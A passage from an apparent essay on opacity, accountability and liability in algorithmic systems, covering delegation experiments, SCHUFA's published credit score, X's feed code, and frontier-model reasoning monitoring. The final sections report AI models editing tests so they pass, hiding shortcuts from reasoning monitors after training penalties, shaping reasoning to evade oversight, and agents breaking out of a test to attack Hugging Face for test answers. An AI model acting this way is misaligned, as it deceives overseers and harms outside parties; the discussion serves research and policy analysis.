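The 15% figure makes the dial look worse than it was, because anyone who moved it even one step away from accuracy counted as cheating. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half cheated as much as possible. The pattern still held when the researchers relabelled the dial and when they compared the numbers reported instead of counting cheats.

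The experiment may also show little about opaque systems. The programs were simple, and a separate group of participants mostly predicted correctly what each set of examples would produce. An investigator who found the dial at "maximize profit" would have had good evidence of what the person who set it wanted. The experiment varied how explicitly people had to ask for a false report, not how easily anyone could read the program. A lender can give vague instructions and still get a legible system, for instance by telling staff to write whatever points table makes the most money.

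The second study had 801 participants, and those offered a program could choose whether to use it. About half delegated whichever method they had, although the researchers had predicted that more would do so with examples or the dial. Those who delegated were about as honest as the people in the first study who had used the same method. So people took advantage of a vague method when they had one, but having one didn't make them more likely to delegate. Nobody in either study could choose between the rules and the dial.

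In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a person and once for a chatbot. Participants judged that about 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating, similar to the share with explicit rules, although human raters put the figure at 40%. The blank text box produced far less cheating than the dial, even though it allowed vague requests such as "get me a good result". Perhaps the dial encouraged cheating by presenting profit as one of the normal settings.

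People were no more likely to ask the chatbot to cheat than to ask a person. In a similar experiment about declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, participants wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a person to declare slightly more, 85.0%.

The larger difference was in how often agents obeyed instructions to cheat fully. Human agents complied in roughly 25% to 40% of cases, depending on the task, even though refusing lost them money. The language models complied in about 60% to 95%. These models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. But a loan officer can object to an improper instruction, and a firm that replaces loan officers with software loses that check, whether the software is a points table or a neural network.

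### Leaving the explanation unread

People can also protect their conscience by not finding out how their choice affects someone else. Economists call this "moral wiggle room", after a 2007 experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) describes the experiment, in which participants could either take $6 and give a stranger $1, or give each person $5. When they could see these amounts, 74% chose the equal split.

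Other participants knew that they would get $6 from the first option and $5 from the second, but not what the stranger would get. There was a 50% chance that the stranger's amounts were swapped, which would make the first option better for both. Participants could click a button to find out for free. 44% didn't click, and 86% of those took the $6. Among those who clicked and learned that taking $6 would leave the stranger with $1, only 25% took it.

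*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed the result in a double-blind version. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) combined 14 studies with 3,332 participants and found that 45% avoided the information. The figure ranged from 16% to 73%, though, and some researchers found no effect in other settings. Small changes in presentation matter a lot. In one experiment, far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose actively between knowing and not knowing, and fewer still when the default was to see the information. Grossman and Hua add that a good deal of the ignorance may come from inattention rather than from looking for an excuse.

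*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) tested a situation much closer to a lender's. Participants acted as loan officers and made decisions about real $10,000 loans, with an AI system predicting each borrower's risk of default. About 80% chose to see the predictions, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they could, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*.

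Participants who earned a bonus if the loans were repaid looked at the predictions more often than people on neutral pay. But they also skipped the explanations more often, especially when they knew that these might include race and gender. In a version that emphasised checking for fairness, the difference was about 10 percentage points. It almost disappeared when the explanations gave arbitrary details instead of race and gender, which suggests that people were avoiding information about discrimination in particular. Participants who did learn that the system had penalised women or non-white borrowers were more likely to overrule it.

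A second experiment found a more innocent reason for skipping explanations. Chan asked participants what they would pay for an explanation of a "high risk" label, before and after telling them that the borrower had spent an employment gap earning a professional certificate. An explanation was worth more after this news, because it could reveal whether the AI had wrongly counted the gap against the borrower, but participants offered 25.6% less. Some loan officers may therefore ignore explanations because they underestimate how useful they are.

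Chan's experiment shows that bonuses can make people less curious, but no participant could be fined for discrimination. Participants also chose only whether to read an existing explanation. If a lender's staff skipped explanations, its model could still produce them, and an examiner could ask to see them. Skipping them may ease a loan officer's conscience, but it leaves the lender's legal exposure much the same.

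### Who gets the blame

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies of observers' reactions. In the last one, men in the United States and Canada read that a technology company had hired almost no women because its first screening gave them lower ratings. The rejected women were suing for intentional discrimination. Participants rated the company's liability at 49 out of 100 if an algorithm had done the screening and 67 if a human resources specialist had. They saw the algorithm as less prejudiced, which accounted for most of the difference.

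The gap is large, but these men weren't necessarily being lenient. The lawsuit required proof of intent, which real judges also find hard to infer from software. The study had no female participants and no questions about disparate impact.

The gap in outrage was smaller in a study of Norwegian technology workers, who averaged 6.2 out of 7 for an algorithm and 6.6 for a person. They read that the screener penalised any CV containing the word "women's". That rule is easy to understand, but participants were still less outraged when an algorithm applied it. A company could therefore get some of this reduction in outrage from a fully legible program.

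Learning about the people behind the algorithm can remove the benefit. In another of the studies, outrage averaged 5.85 for a human screener and 5.52 for an algorithm of unknown origin. It averaged 5.83 when the algorithm came from a company known for treating women badly, and 4.96 when it came from an egalitarian company. A plaintiff who can't interpret a model may benefit from looking for evidence about its makers instead.

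Outrage at the company, rather than at its tool, was less predictable. Participants disliked hiring by algorithm before they heard about any discrimination, and afterwards they were about equally outraged at a company that had used an algorithm and one that had used a person. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) found the opposite of the earlier result about motives. Across four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a person who did the same thing. Business Law Today's *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous to Employers* warns defence lawyers that likely jurors are worried about AI bias in hiring, including well over 90% of Americans aged 65 and over. Survey answers don't show how jurors would decide a case, but an employer would be unwise to rely on jurors' sympathy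 for its software.

All of these comparisons are between machines and people. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) instead compares AI systems that gave a simple explanation for a harmful decision with systems that gave none. Across three studies with 1,153 participants, whether a system gave an explanation made no difference to how much people blamed it, its developers or its users. But developers and users got more blame if the explanation was plainly discriminatory, for example because it cited race or gender. So a company seems to benefit from withholding an explanation only when the explanation is damning. These were short post-hoc explanations, however, and people might react differently if they could read the system's whole decision rule.

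A company can also escape some of the blame when people assign fault to the AI itself. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American mock jurors stories about accidental harm involving generative AI, such as an AI system that deleted a business's data. Participants divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. Of the 190 whose answers passed the researchers' checks, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one story. One participant assigned 65% of the fault to the AI and none to the company, "since it wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

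The researchers then told participants that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the blame again. Three participants had started with exactly the same division in a story about a leaked manuscript. The last column shows what the company would owe on damages of $100,000 if each defendant paid only for its own share:

| Participant | Victim | Company | User | AI | Company owes |
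|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | |
| A, second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | | $55,000 |
| B, second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | | $47,000 |
| C, second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | | $30,000 |

Participant A moved all of the AI's share of the blame to the company, B divided it among the others in proportion to the blame they already had, and C reduced the company's share. Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 moved at least some of its share to the victim or the user. Many of those 71 divided it proportionally, as B did, but 26 gave the victim or user more than a proportional share.

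This would be bad for victims if real juries did the same. It is less clear that such judgments reward opacity, because none of the stories involved a legible program. Participants might have let the company off just as easily if a ten-line script had deleted the files. In a final round, participants learned legal rules under which a small change in assigned fault could eliminate the victim's compensation or make one defendant pay for everything. They rarely moved their answers across those thresholds.

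### The missing experiment

The experiments support the claim that vague control makes it morally easier to ask for a bad result. They don't show that firms choose opaque systems because of the law. The people instructing machines had no legal liability to avoid, and almost none of them chose between designs. The nearest exception is a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, in which participants picked an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. But they chose by results, and nothing suggests that the machine's legibility mattered to them.

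*Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* (Hellman, 2025) quotes a researcher who believes companies hurt themselves by disclosing how they use AI in hiring, because disclosure invites legal action. An employer could keep quiet about either a checklist or a ranking model.

A direct test would let participants choose the design and change only the liability rule. They could play lenders who decide which other participants receive small amounts of real money. Each lender would either write a points table or select past cases to train a model. The researchers would make the two tools equally accurate and easy to use, and pay lenders extra for turning away members of one group. They would then assign each lender to one of four rules:

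| Liability rule | When the lender pays a fine | Expected effect on choice of the model, if lenders respond to the law |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Baseline |
| Intent | An investigator proves that the lender meant to exclude the group | More lenders choose it |
| Results | An audit finds that the tool rejects the group more often without good reason | Little change |
| Reasons | The lender can't accurately explain a refusal | Fewer choose it |

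Suppose 40% of lenders choose the model when there is no liability and 60% choose it under the intent rule. The threat of a fine would then account for the 20-point difference, and the 40% would have other motives, such as a clearer conscience or curiosity about the model. If 60% chose it in both cases, the intent rule would have had no effect on lenders' choice of design, however many lenders used the model to discriminate.

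The researchers would also need to give lenders a realistic chance of being caught. To measure that chance, they could first ask another group of participants to act as investigators, who would read the points tables, examine the lenders' instructions and run test applications through the models. The share of deliberate exclusions that the investigators proved under each design would replace the invented values of p, 0.30 and 0.10, used earlier for the two lending systems. The researchers could then tell the lenders these rates before the lenders chose a design.

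Even a clear result would come from individuals choosing alone with small sums at stake. In a bank, the person who wants the model may have to persuade a validation team and a lawyer, neither of whom earns a bonus for approving more profitable loans. Repeating the experiment with compliance staff, or with groups that must agree on a design, would show whether such colleagues weaken the incentive or just give better advice on how to exploit it.

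## How organisations have changed their systems under scrutiny

Some companies have redesigned their software while courts and regulators were examining it. In early 2026, two companies changed their systems, making one more legible and the other less. SCHUFA, the German credit agency, replaced a secret score with a table of points that anyone can add up. X rebuilt its feed around a neural network and dropped most of the ranking rules its engineers had written by hand.

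### A score people can add up

SCHUFA introduced its new score on 17 March 2026. The old scores drew on about 250 data points, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. The new one has twelve criteria. SCHUFA explains that each criterion gives a published number of points and that the total ranges from 100 to 999. Companies and consumers now see the same score.

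Payment history can earn the most points. Someone with no defaults on record gets 264, while someone who has just settled a default gets 100, rising to 152 after two years. SCHUFA doesn't calculate a score while a default is still open.

Several other criteria reward people for staying put. Suppose a woman with no defaults has had the same address and the same overdraft account for ten years, and has never had a credit card. She moves to another city for work and takes out her first card. Under the rules that SCHUFA publishes for each criterion, five of her twelve lines look like this:

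| Criterion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 264 | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 49 | 49 |
| Age of current address | 63 | 0 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 24 | 0 |
| Applications for accounts and cards in the past year | 117 | 82 |
| Total for these five | 517 | 395 |

She loses 122 points without missing a payment. Getting a credit card accounts for 24 of them, because the score gives 24 points for having no card and none for having a new one. SCHUFA explains that people without a card pose no credit card risk, and that it takes time to see how someone handles one.

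The 82 comes from *Umbruch in der Score-Welt?*, lecture slides by the law professor Blasek (2025). She also finds it odd that three applications within 28 days count as one and leave 82 points, while three applications over three months leave none. She asks whether people are just moving from one black box to the next if SCHUFA's only justification is its statistics. Anyone can trace a result through the table, but they can't check whether the repayment data support the points.

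### What was secret about the old score

heise online's *NextGen Scoring*, written while SCHUFA was still developing its new score, reports that the company planned to keep using logistic regression, so the new score did not replace a neural network. Logistic regression gives each input a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The same method can just as easily produce a points table or a secret formula.

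The old scores were still hard to follow. SCHUFA had six for different industries and more than 50 in total, including models made for particular customers. Applying for a credit card affected six factors, including the number of cards and the age of the oldest card. The effect of one factor could also depend on the others. When people asked how a new contract would change their score, SCHUFA could only say that it depended on the individual case.

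However, most of the opacity came from secrecy. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that SCHUFA's scoring formula and its weights were trade secrets, and a court judgment published by Gesetze Bayern (2025) still described them that way in April 2025. SCHUFA had shown its methods to the data protection authority, and business customers could see the whole algorithm if they signed a confidentiality agreement, but the people being scored could not see it.

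Not every old score was necessarily a regression. SCHUFA says on a general page that it uses both logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, but doesn't say which scores use which. Some of the customer-specific models may therefore have been opaque in both senses.

The redesign apparently left the score somewhat less accurate than it could have been. A SCHUFA manager told heise online that newer data alone would have made the score significantly better at separating good risks from bad ones. Because SCHUFA also dropped criteria that were hard to explain, such as the number of credit cards, he said the score was only about as accurate as before. He gave no figures. SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, also ruled out complex AI models because of the further "loss of explainability".

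### How much the courts had to do with it

SCHUFA gives other reasons for the change. It says people take out more small loans and use more comparison websites than when it developed the previous scores, and that they want more control over their data. According to Blasek, SCHUFA traces its transparency campaign to 2022 and credits a 2018 report by a council of consumer experts. The EU court ruling that treated its scores as automated decisions came later, in December 2023.

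But the lawsuit behind that ruling began before the campaign. In 2018 a bank refused a woman a €5,000 loan after SCHUFA gave her a score of 85.96%, although she had no negative entries on file. She complained, then sued, and in October 2021 the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred her case to the EU's highest court, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. So when the project started, SCHUFA already knew that the EU court would examine its scores. In February 2024 the German government also proposed a law that would have made credit agencies disclose how they weighted the most influential criteria.

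Huertas, a lawyer who advises financial firms, writes that the EU rulings made SCHUFA's old approach untenable, although SCHUFA describes its reforms as voluntary. Both could be true, because the courts required an explanation of each score but not a points table, and the EU court had expressly said that companies need not disclose their algorithms. SCHUFA could in principle have kept its formula and generated individual explanations. With data on 68 million people, publishing one table may have been cheaper than explaining 50 scores case by case.

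The announcement weakened SCHUFA's defence of its existing scores in court. When the woman's case returned to Wiesbaden in late 2025, the judges ordered the data protection authority to make SCHUFA explain her score. General information about the method was not enough, according to the court's press release, which IHK Saarland reprinted. Because SCHUFA had promised a fully transparent score that April, the judges saw no plausible reason for it to keep refusing a detailed explanation of the old one. A company still selling opaque scores might therefore hesitate to promise a legible one. However, the ruling was open to appeal, and the court let SCHUFA keep its formulas secret.

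Publication may also have affected which criteria SCHUFA kept. SCHUFA acknowledges that its old industry scores could use a person's date of birth, and Blasek notes that it dropped both age and neighbourhood from the new score. A published criterion that deducted points for being young would have been hard to defend, but other criteria could still produce much of the same effect. For example, a person must have had a credit card for 15 years to get all 81 points for that criterion, which is impossible for a 22-year-old.

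A simple table may also avoid being classed as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which puts software that scores people's creditworthiness in that class only if it counts as an AI system. Blasek argues that the app that displays the points falls outside the definition because it only does simple arithmetic. It is less clear whether the Act covers the statistical work used to choose the twelve criteria, and there was no official answer when she gave her lecture.

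### Why most lenders still use the old scores

The new score is slowly replacing the six industry scores. Huertas and SCHUFA both say that about a quarter of the companies that bought those scores were using the new one at its launch. SCHUFA adds that only eight of its 100 largest customers had switched. It expected about half of all customers, and 25 of the largest 100, to switch by the end of 2026.

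BIIA (2025), reposting a report from the newspaper *Handelsblatt*, said that about two-thirds of the largest customers had agreed to switch. But SCHUFA had postponed the launch, planned for late 2025, because too few companies had converted their systems.

Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get its approval before they change scores, so SCHUFA will keep the old ones available until the end of 2028. This requirement would presumably also slow down a bank that wanted to adopt boosted trees, since it isn't aimed at legible designs. In the meantime, a customer might calculate a score of 800 points at home and then apply to a bank that still uses an old score she can't see.

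Some secret scores may remain after 2028. When heise online described the project, SCHUFA planned to exclude models made for individual customers. The 85.96% score in the Wiesbaden case came from such a model, built for one bank's consumer loans. The plaintiff could now add up her points on the public table, but that might not explain why she was refused.

### People start arguing about the criteria

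In June 2026 vzbv, the federation of consumer organisations, published a study of complaints that advice centres had received between March and May. It showed that many people still couldn't find out why their rating had changed. The new table explains only the new score, so someone whose rating fell from "excellent" to "good" can't work out how the old score was calculated.

Other people could now dispute specific entries in the table. One person who objected to losing points for moving house asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" Another argued that the entry for the oldest credit card discriminates against young people and anyone who has never needed a card. A man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts had a score of 695. One person wanted SCHUFA to correct how long he had lived at his address, and learned that he would have to pay for an official certificate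 to prove it. He can see in the published table that this entry can be worth up to 94 points.

The study can't show how common such complaints are, either among people who seek advice or in the population, and vzbv warns of this, because the advice centres wrote up particularly striking cases. There is also no matching collection of complaints about the old scores. SCHUFA launched a free account along with the new score, which probably led more people to look at their ratings. By its own figures, reported by Huertas, 83% of consumers stayed in the same rating class, 9% moved up and 8% moved down. If that held for all 68 million people in its files, more than five million would have moved down and had a new reason to complain, however the table was worded.

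Still, nobody could have objected to the exact points for an old credit card while the points were secret. A legible design seems to have made SCHUFA easier to criticise, as the theory about exposure predicts. But these are complaints to advice centres, and an unpopular criterion isn't necessarily unlawful. SCHUFA can also respond by changing a single line. It says it is working on how the score treats people who switch providers, which was one of the main grievances in the study.

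Publication affects behaviour too. Some people told the advice centres that they felt pressure to avoid cheaper banks or phone contracts in case switching lowered their score, though staying with an expensive bank doesn't make anyone better at repaying loans. SCHUFA has reduced one such penalty. Applications and inquiries now count for around 20% of the score, compared with 40% in the old score for banks, a change SCHUFA attributes to differences in how people shop.

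### X takes the labels out of its code

Twitter, now X, published much of its ranking code in March 2023. The code contained hundreds of hand-designed features, according to helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*. A file from the time listed some of the weights in readable form. The weight was about −369 for the chance that a user would report a post, and +75 for the chance that a user would reply and the author would then engage with the reply. A neural network produced the predictions to which these weights applied, so the system wasn't a legible design even then. But parts of it were easy to read, and critics found labels that identified posts by Elon Musk, by Republicans and by Democrats.

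Those labels may have looked worse than they were. Twitter said at the time that it used them only for internal statistics, and a label alone doesn't show that the ranking favoured anyone. But journalists didn't need expertise to understand a line of code that checked whether a tweet's author was Elon Musk.

The code that X published in January 2026 has no such lines. X wrote that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, now uses what a user has liked, replied to and shared to predict the chance of each of 15 reactions to a candidate post, such as a like, a reply, a block or a report. The software multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results.

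In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, social scientist Gregor Wiedemann considers X's new code less transparent than the old. He says the earlier versions openly showed a preference for Musk's posts and measurements that favoured Republicans, and that such preferences are now inside the model. In his view, Musk no longer has to tell programmers to favour right-wing content, because the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform.

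He is clearly right about what outsiders can read. His claim about the feed's political slant is harder to assess, because he reports no measurements of it and the old system also rewarded posts that got reactions. To test the claim, researchers would need to compare what test accounts see, as they would for any other opaque recommender.

### The parts that could still be read

X kept more hand-written rules than its announcement might suggest. The software filters out duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked accounts or with muted words. It lowers scores for authors who appear repeatedly and adjusts scores for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. A final filter removes spam and violent content, among other things.

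The most important readable part is the list of weights, and X withheld it. PPC Land (2026) found that the January release also lacked the training data, the trained model and the advertising code that Musk had promised. A small example with invented figures shows why the weights matter. Suppose a like is worth 1 point and a block −50, and X is deciding what a reply should be worth:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a block | Score if a reply is worth 10 | Score if a reply is worth 2 |
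|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A soup recipe | 10% | 1% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| An insult to a politician | 4% | 4% | 0.2% | 0.34 | 0.02 |

The insult ranks higher if the system assigns a high value to replies and lower if it doesn't, although the model's predictions are the same in both cases. Fifteen such values would make a short list. Leaving them out is ordinary secrecy, which a court order could end, but a court order could not make the transformer less complex.

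X (2026) released more in May, including advertising code, tools for classifying posts, and a small trained model that outsiders can run. Researchers can give that model different histories and see how its predictions change, much as the journalists did with Rotterdam's welfare model. But it has only two layers and may not behave like the model that ranks the real feed. The description published with it still gives the scoring formula without the weights.

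### Why X gave up its hand-written features

X gave an engineering reason for removing the features, writing that their removal greatly simplified the systems that prepare data and run the model. It published no comparison of how well the old and new systems predict what users do, so it is hard to say how much accuracy mattered.

No source yet shows that X had a legal motive for the design. X's description doesn't mention the law, and neither Wiedemann nor PPC Land suggests that liability influenced the design. The new code appeared about six weeks after the European Commission fined X, but none of the breaches behind that fine concerned the feed. American courts have been more lenient towards feeds that learn from clicks than towards rules that favour particular content, so X may have gained some legal protection without seeking it.

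X could also have hidden its ranking rules more simply by publishing nothing, as its main competitors do. That makes it less likely that the company replaced its hand-written features to conceal them. However, publishing code without the informative parts could earn it credit for openness at little risk. Emails from the engineers who planned the change might show why the company made it, but none are public.

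### Which way the law pushed

SCHUFA offers better evidence than X that companies respond to law, and it moved towards legibility. It gave up an improvement in accuracy while courts were demanding explanations, citing explainability as the reason. But it had also faced years of bad publicity and had a chief executive who wanted change, so the decision can't be attributed to the rulings alone. X had much weaker duties to explain its feed, so it had little legal reason to keep the readable features once its engineers wanted to drop them.

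Surveys can ask companies directly why they chose their models, but the answers depend on how the survey defines the choice. Experian's *Die Kluft bei der ML-Nutzung im Kreditrisikobereich* (2025), a study by the research firm Forrester, counts advanced methods such as XGBoost as machine learning and logistic regression as traditional scoring. By that definition, a lender that switched from SCHUFA's secret regression to its public points table would count as using traditional scoring both before and after. A survey about legibility would need to ask how many inputs a model has, who can see the weights and which alternatives the lender rejected.

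A survey of lenders would also have to allow for selective answers. A bank will readily tell a researcher that it chose a simple model to satisfy its regulator, but it is unlikely to admit that it chose a complicated one to make discrimination harder to prove. The survey could therefore find many lenders that the law had pushed towards legible designs and almost none that it had pushed the other way, even if both were common. Former employees, or vendors that lost the contract, might be more candid in interviews.

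CRIF, a German credit agency that competes with SCHUFA, also uses logistic regression, according to its *FAQs about self disclosure*, so it could probably publish a points table without changing its method. Section 37a, the new German law on scoring, was due to take effect in November 2026. If CRIF and other agencies also publish their weights under it, SCHUFA's change will look more like a response to the law and less like one chief executive's preference.

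## Frontier models: written reasoning, published behaviour rules and safety records

A frontier developer can't do what SCHUFA did, because nobody knows how to write a points table that can debug a program or summarise a contract. Every competitive design is therefore a large, opaque neural network, and the developer can only decide how much else to make readable. It can keep the model's reasoning in ordinary words, publish the rules it wants the model to follow, and record and release what went wrong in tests. All of this would help an investigator, and some would also help a plaintiff.

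### Reasoning in words

A model asked to repair a program that fails its automated tests might instead edit the tests so that they always pass. Someone who sees only the finished code could miss this among thousands of changed lines. But many models write out their reasoning first, and it may include a sentence like "This is hard to fix, so I'll make the test return true." A second model can search for such sentences in far more text than people could read.

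*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning works. On long, difficult tasks, a model of the usual kind has to write down intermediate steps, because the text serves as its working memory. On easier tasks it doesn't need to, but it often mentions its plans anyway. Bowen Baker and other researchers at OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught 95% of the cheating in a set of coding tasks, while one that saw only the model's actions caught 60%.

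Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor models' written reasoning fragile, because ordinary engineering decisions could end it. Rewarding only correct answers in training may turn the reasoning into a shorthand that people can't follow, and rewarding presentable reasoning may change the text without changing the behaviour. A new design might also reason in long lists of numbers instead of text. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure how well others can monitor their models' reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

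A later paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), separates three failures: the reasoning omits the relevant information, includes it in a form that readers can't understand, or states it clearly to a monitor that still gets the answer wrong. The first is the most serious, because no reader can recover missing information. It is also becoming more likely, because recent models can do more without writing anything down. The researchers trained models to write more informative reasoning, including models whose reasoning had deteriorated, but they don't yet know how well the gains would survive further training or deliberate evasion.

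A model may also be able to control what it writes in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at shaping its reasoning when asked, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test for this ability didn't exist yet. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. In the coding example, an inspector could still find the altered test, but if a model gave slightly worse advice than it could have, its reasoning might be the only evidence.

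### When training penalised the text

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes figures on how a penalty can change written reasoning. The company analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that penalised shortcuts such as the altered test. The penalty also reached the model's reasoning by accident.

Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty on the text probably caused the drop in the first run.

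To see what an overseer would have noticed, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that their number rose by the same 26%:

| Shortcuts | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Admitted shortcuts fell by 10% in the run while total shortcuts rose by a quarter, so an overseer who counted only the admitted ones would have seen an improvement. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

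Liability might affect companies in a similar way. If courts learn about faults mainly from companies' own reports, they will punish reported faults more reliably than unreported ones, and companies may report less without having fewer faults. But training adjusts a model automatically and repeatedly, while a developer may face only a few such lawsuits in a decade and can consult its lawyers beforehand. A company can also be punished for leaving an incident out of a report, whereas the model lost nothing by leaving a shortcut out of its reasoning. The experiment was also one small run, although Baker's team had already found that penalising a model's reasoning could teach it to cheat without saying so.

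### Reasoning logs as evidence

Plaintiffs could use a model's written reasoning much as they use a company's emails. It supplies some of the evidence of intent that Bathaee found missing from black boxes. If an agent wrote that a server belonged to another company and then broke into it, the text could show that the developer had a warning on file and failed to read it, though it wouldn't prove that the developer wanted the break-in. If the model reasoned only in numbers, the developer would have no such warning on file.

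For now this risk is mostly theoretical. None of the lawsuits described below penalises a developer for keeping its models' reasoning readable. Developers also need readable reasoning for their own purposes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the company's account in KQED, the agents chose that target because they had reasoned that it might be storing the answers to their test. Without readable reasoning, OpenAI would have found it much harder to learn this and would have had less to tell investigators who wanted to know whether it could happen again.

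The commercial reasons for hiding or abandoning written reasoning are stronger. A competitor can train its own model on the outputs of a better one (distillation), and full reasoning makes good training material. Writing thousands of words before each answer is also slow and expensive. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it showed customers a summary instead of the original reasoning and cited competitive advantage as one reason.

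OpenAI also used summaries to help with oversight. It wanted to leave the original reasoning untrained so that it could monitor it, but untrained reasoning might contain things unfit for customers. A law requiring OpenAI to show everyone the full text would have given the company a reason to make the text presentable, and the Google result suggests that doing so can make reasoning less informative. Overseers may therefore learn more from reasoning that only they can read.

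### OpenAI's Model Spec in *Raine*

A developer can also publish the rules it trains a model to follow, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT over several months, killed himself. They argued that the Model Spec gave conflicting instructions, because the model was supposed to refuse to help with self-harm but also to assume that users had good intentions.

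In October Adam's parents amended the complaint to compare OpenAI's rules over time. In 2022 the company wanted its model to refuse requests for self-harm content. By May 2024 it wanted the model to give distressed users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources. OpenAI revised the rules again in February 2025, two months before Adam died. The parents alleged that the company had intentionally weakened its safeguards to keep people talking to the model.

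The published versions were convenient evidence because they had dates, OpenAI couldn't dispute their wording, and the parents could get them without a court order. Like a written line in a points table, they made the change easier to prove than if OpenAI had made it only by choosing different training examples.

The parents' case rested mainly on the conversations themselves, though, and on their allegation that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. They could have sued without the Model Spec, but would have found it harder to argue that the company had intended the behaviour. OpenAI could also cite the rules in its defence, since they called for crisis resources. The company denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

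OpenAI kept publishing its rules after the lawsuit. In December 2025 it added principles for users under 18, and the next month Anthropic published a much longer document about how its models should behave. Either company could still have reacted by writing less specific rules. Researchers could check for this by counting how many instructions in each successive version are precise enough for an outsider to test.

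Openness with officials may have earned OpenAI some goodwill. According to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was "encouraged" by a talk with its chief executive a month after the Raines sued, and thought the company was working quickly to make changes. But Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive in June 2026, and its complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's own page about parental controls, as University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026) notes. The Florida Attorney General could vouch from personal knowledge only for the defendants' public statements, and pleaded everything else "upon information and belief". Published statements are the easiest evidence for a state to get, because it can use them before it has seen any internal documents.

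### Meta's secret standards

Meta also had detailed rules but kept them internal. Reuters obtained the document and reported in August 2025 that it allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, called the passages a mistake and removed them. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation within a day.

Werner (2025) reports in *California AG to AI Industry* that Bonta and 44 other attorneys general then sent a warning letter to 12 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Apple. Companies whose rules had not leaked also received the letter, but the leak hurt Meta most because reporters could quote a sentence its staff had approved. If the chatbots had learned the same behaviour without a written rule, Meta could have called it a malfunction.

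A company could conclude that it should write fewer rules, or that it should publish them. Publication would probably have prevented this scandal, because Meta would have been unlikely to put that passage on its website. SCHUFA's new score may show the same effect, because the agency dropped age when it made its criteria public. Keeping written rules secret seems worse for a company than publishing them or having none, at least if they leak. A company with no written rules avoids both leaks and the embarrassment of publication, but it still has to tell the people who train and grade its models what a good answer is.

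### California's case against OpenAI

The July break-out led to the most important test so far of whether safety records hurt the company that keeps them. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states wanted an explanation from the company. California subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued it on 16 November 2026, alleging public nuisance and unfair competition, which under California law includes deceiving the public.

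California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports two more OpenAI disclosures used in the lawsuit.

| Evidence | Where it came from | What Bonta argues from it |
|---|---|---|
| The attack lasted about two and a half days before OpenAI knew | Hugging Face, which told OpenAI | Monitoring was inadequate |
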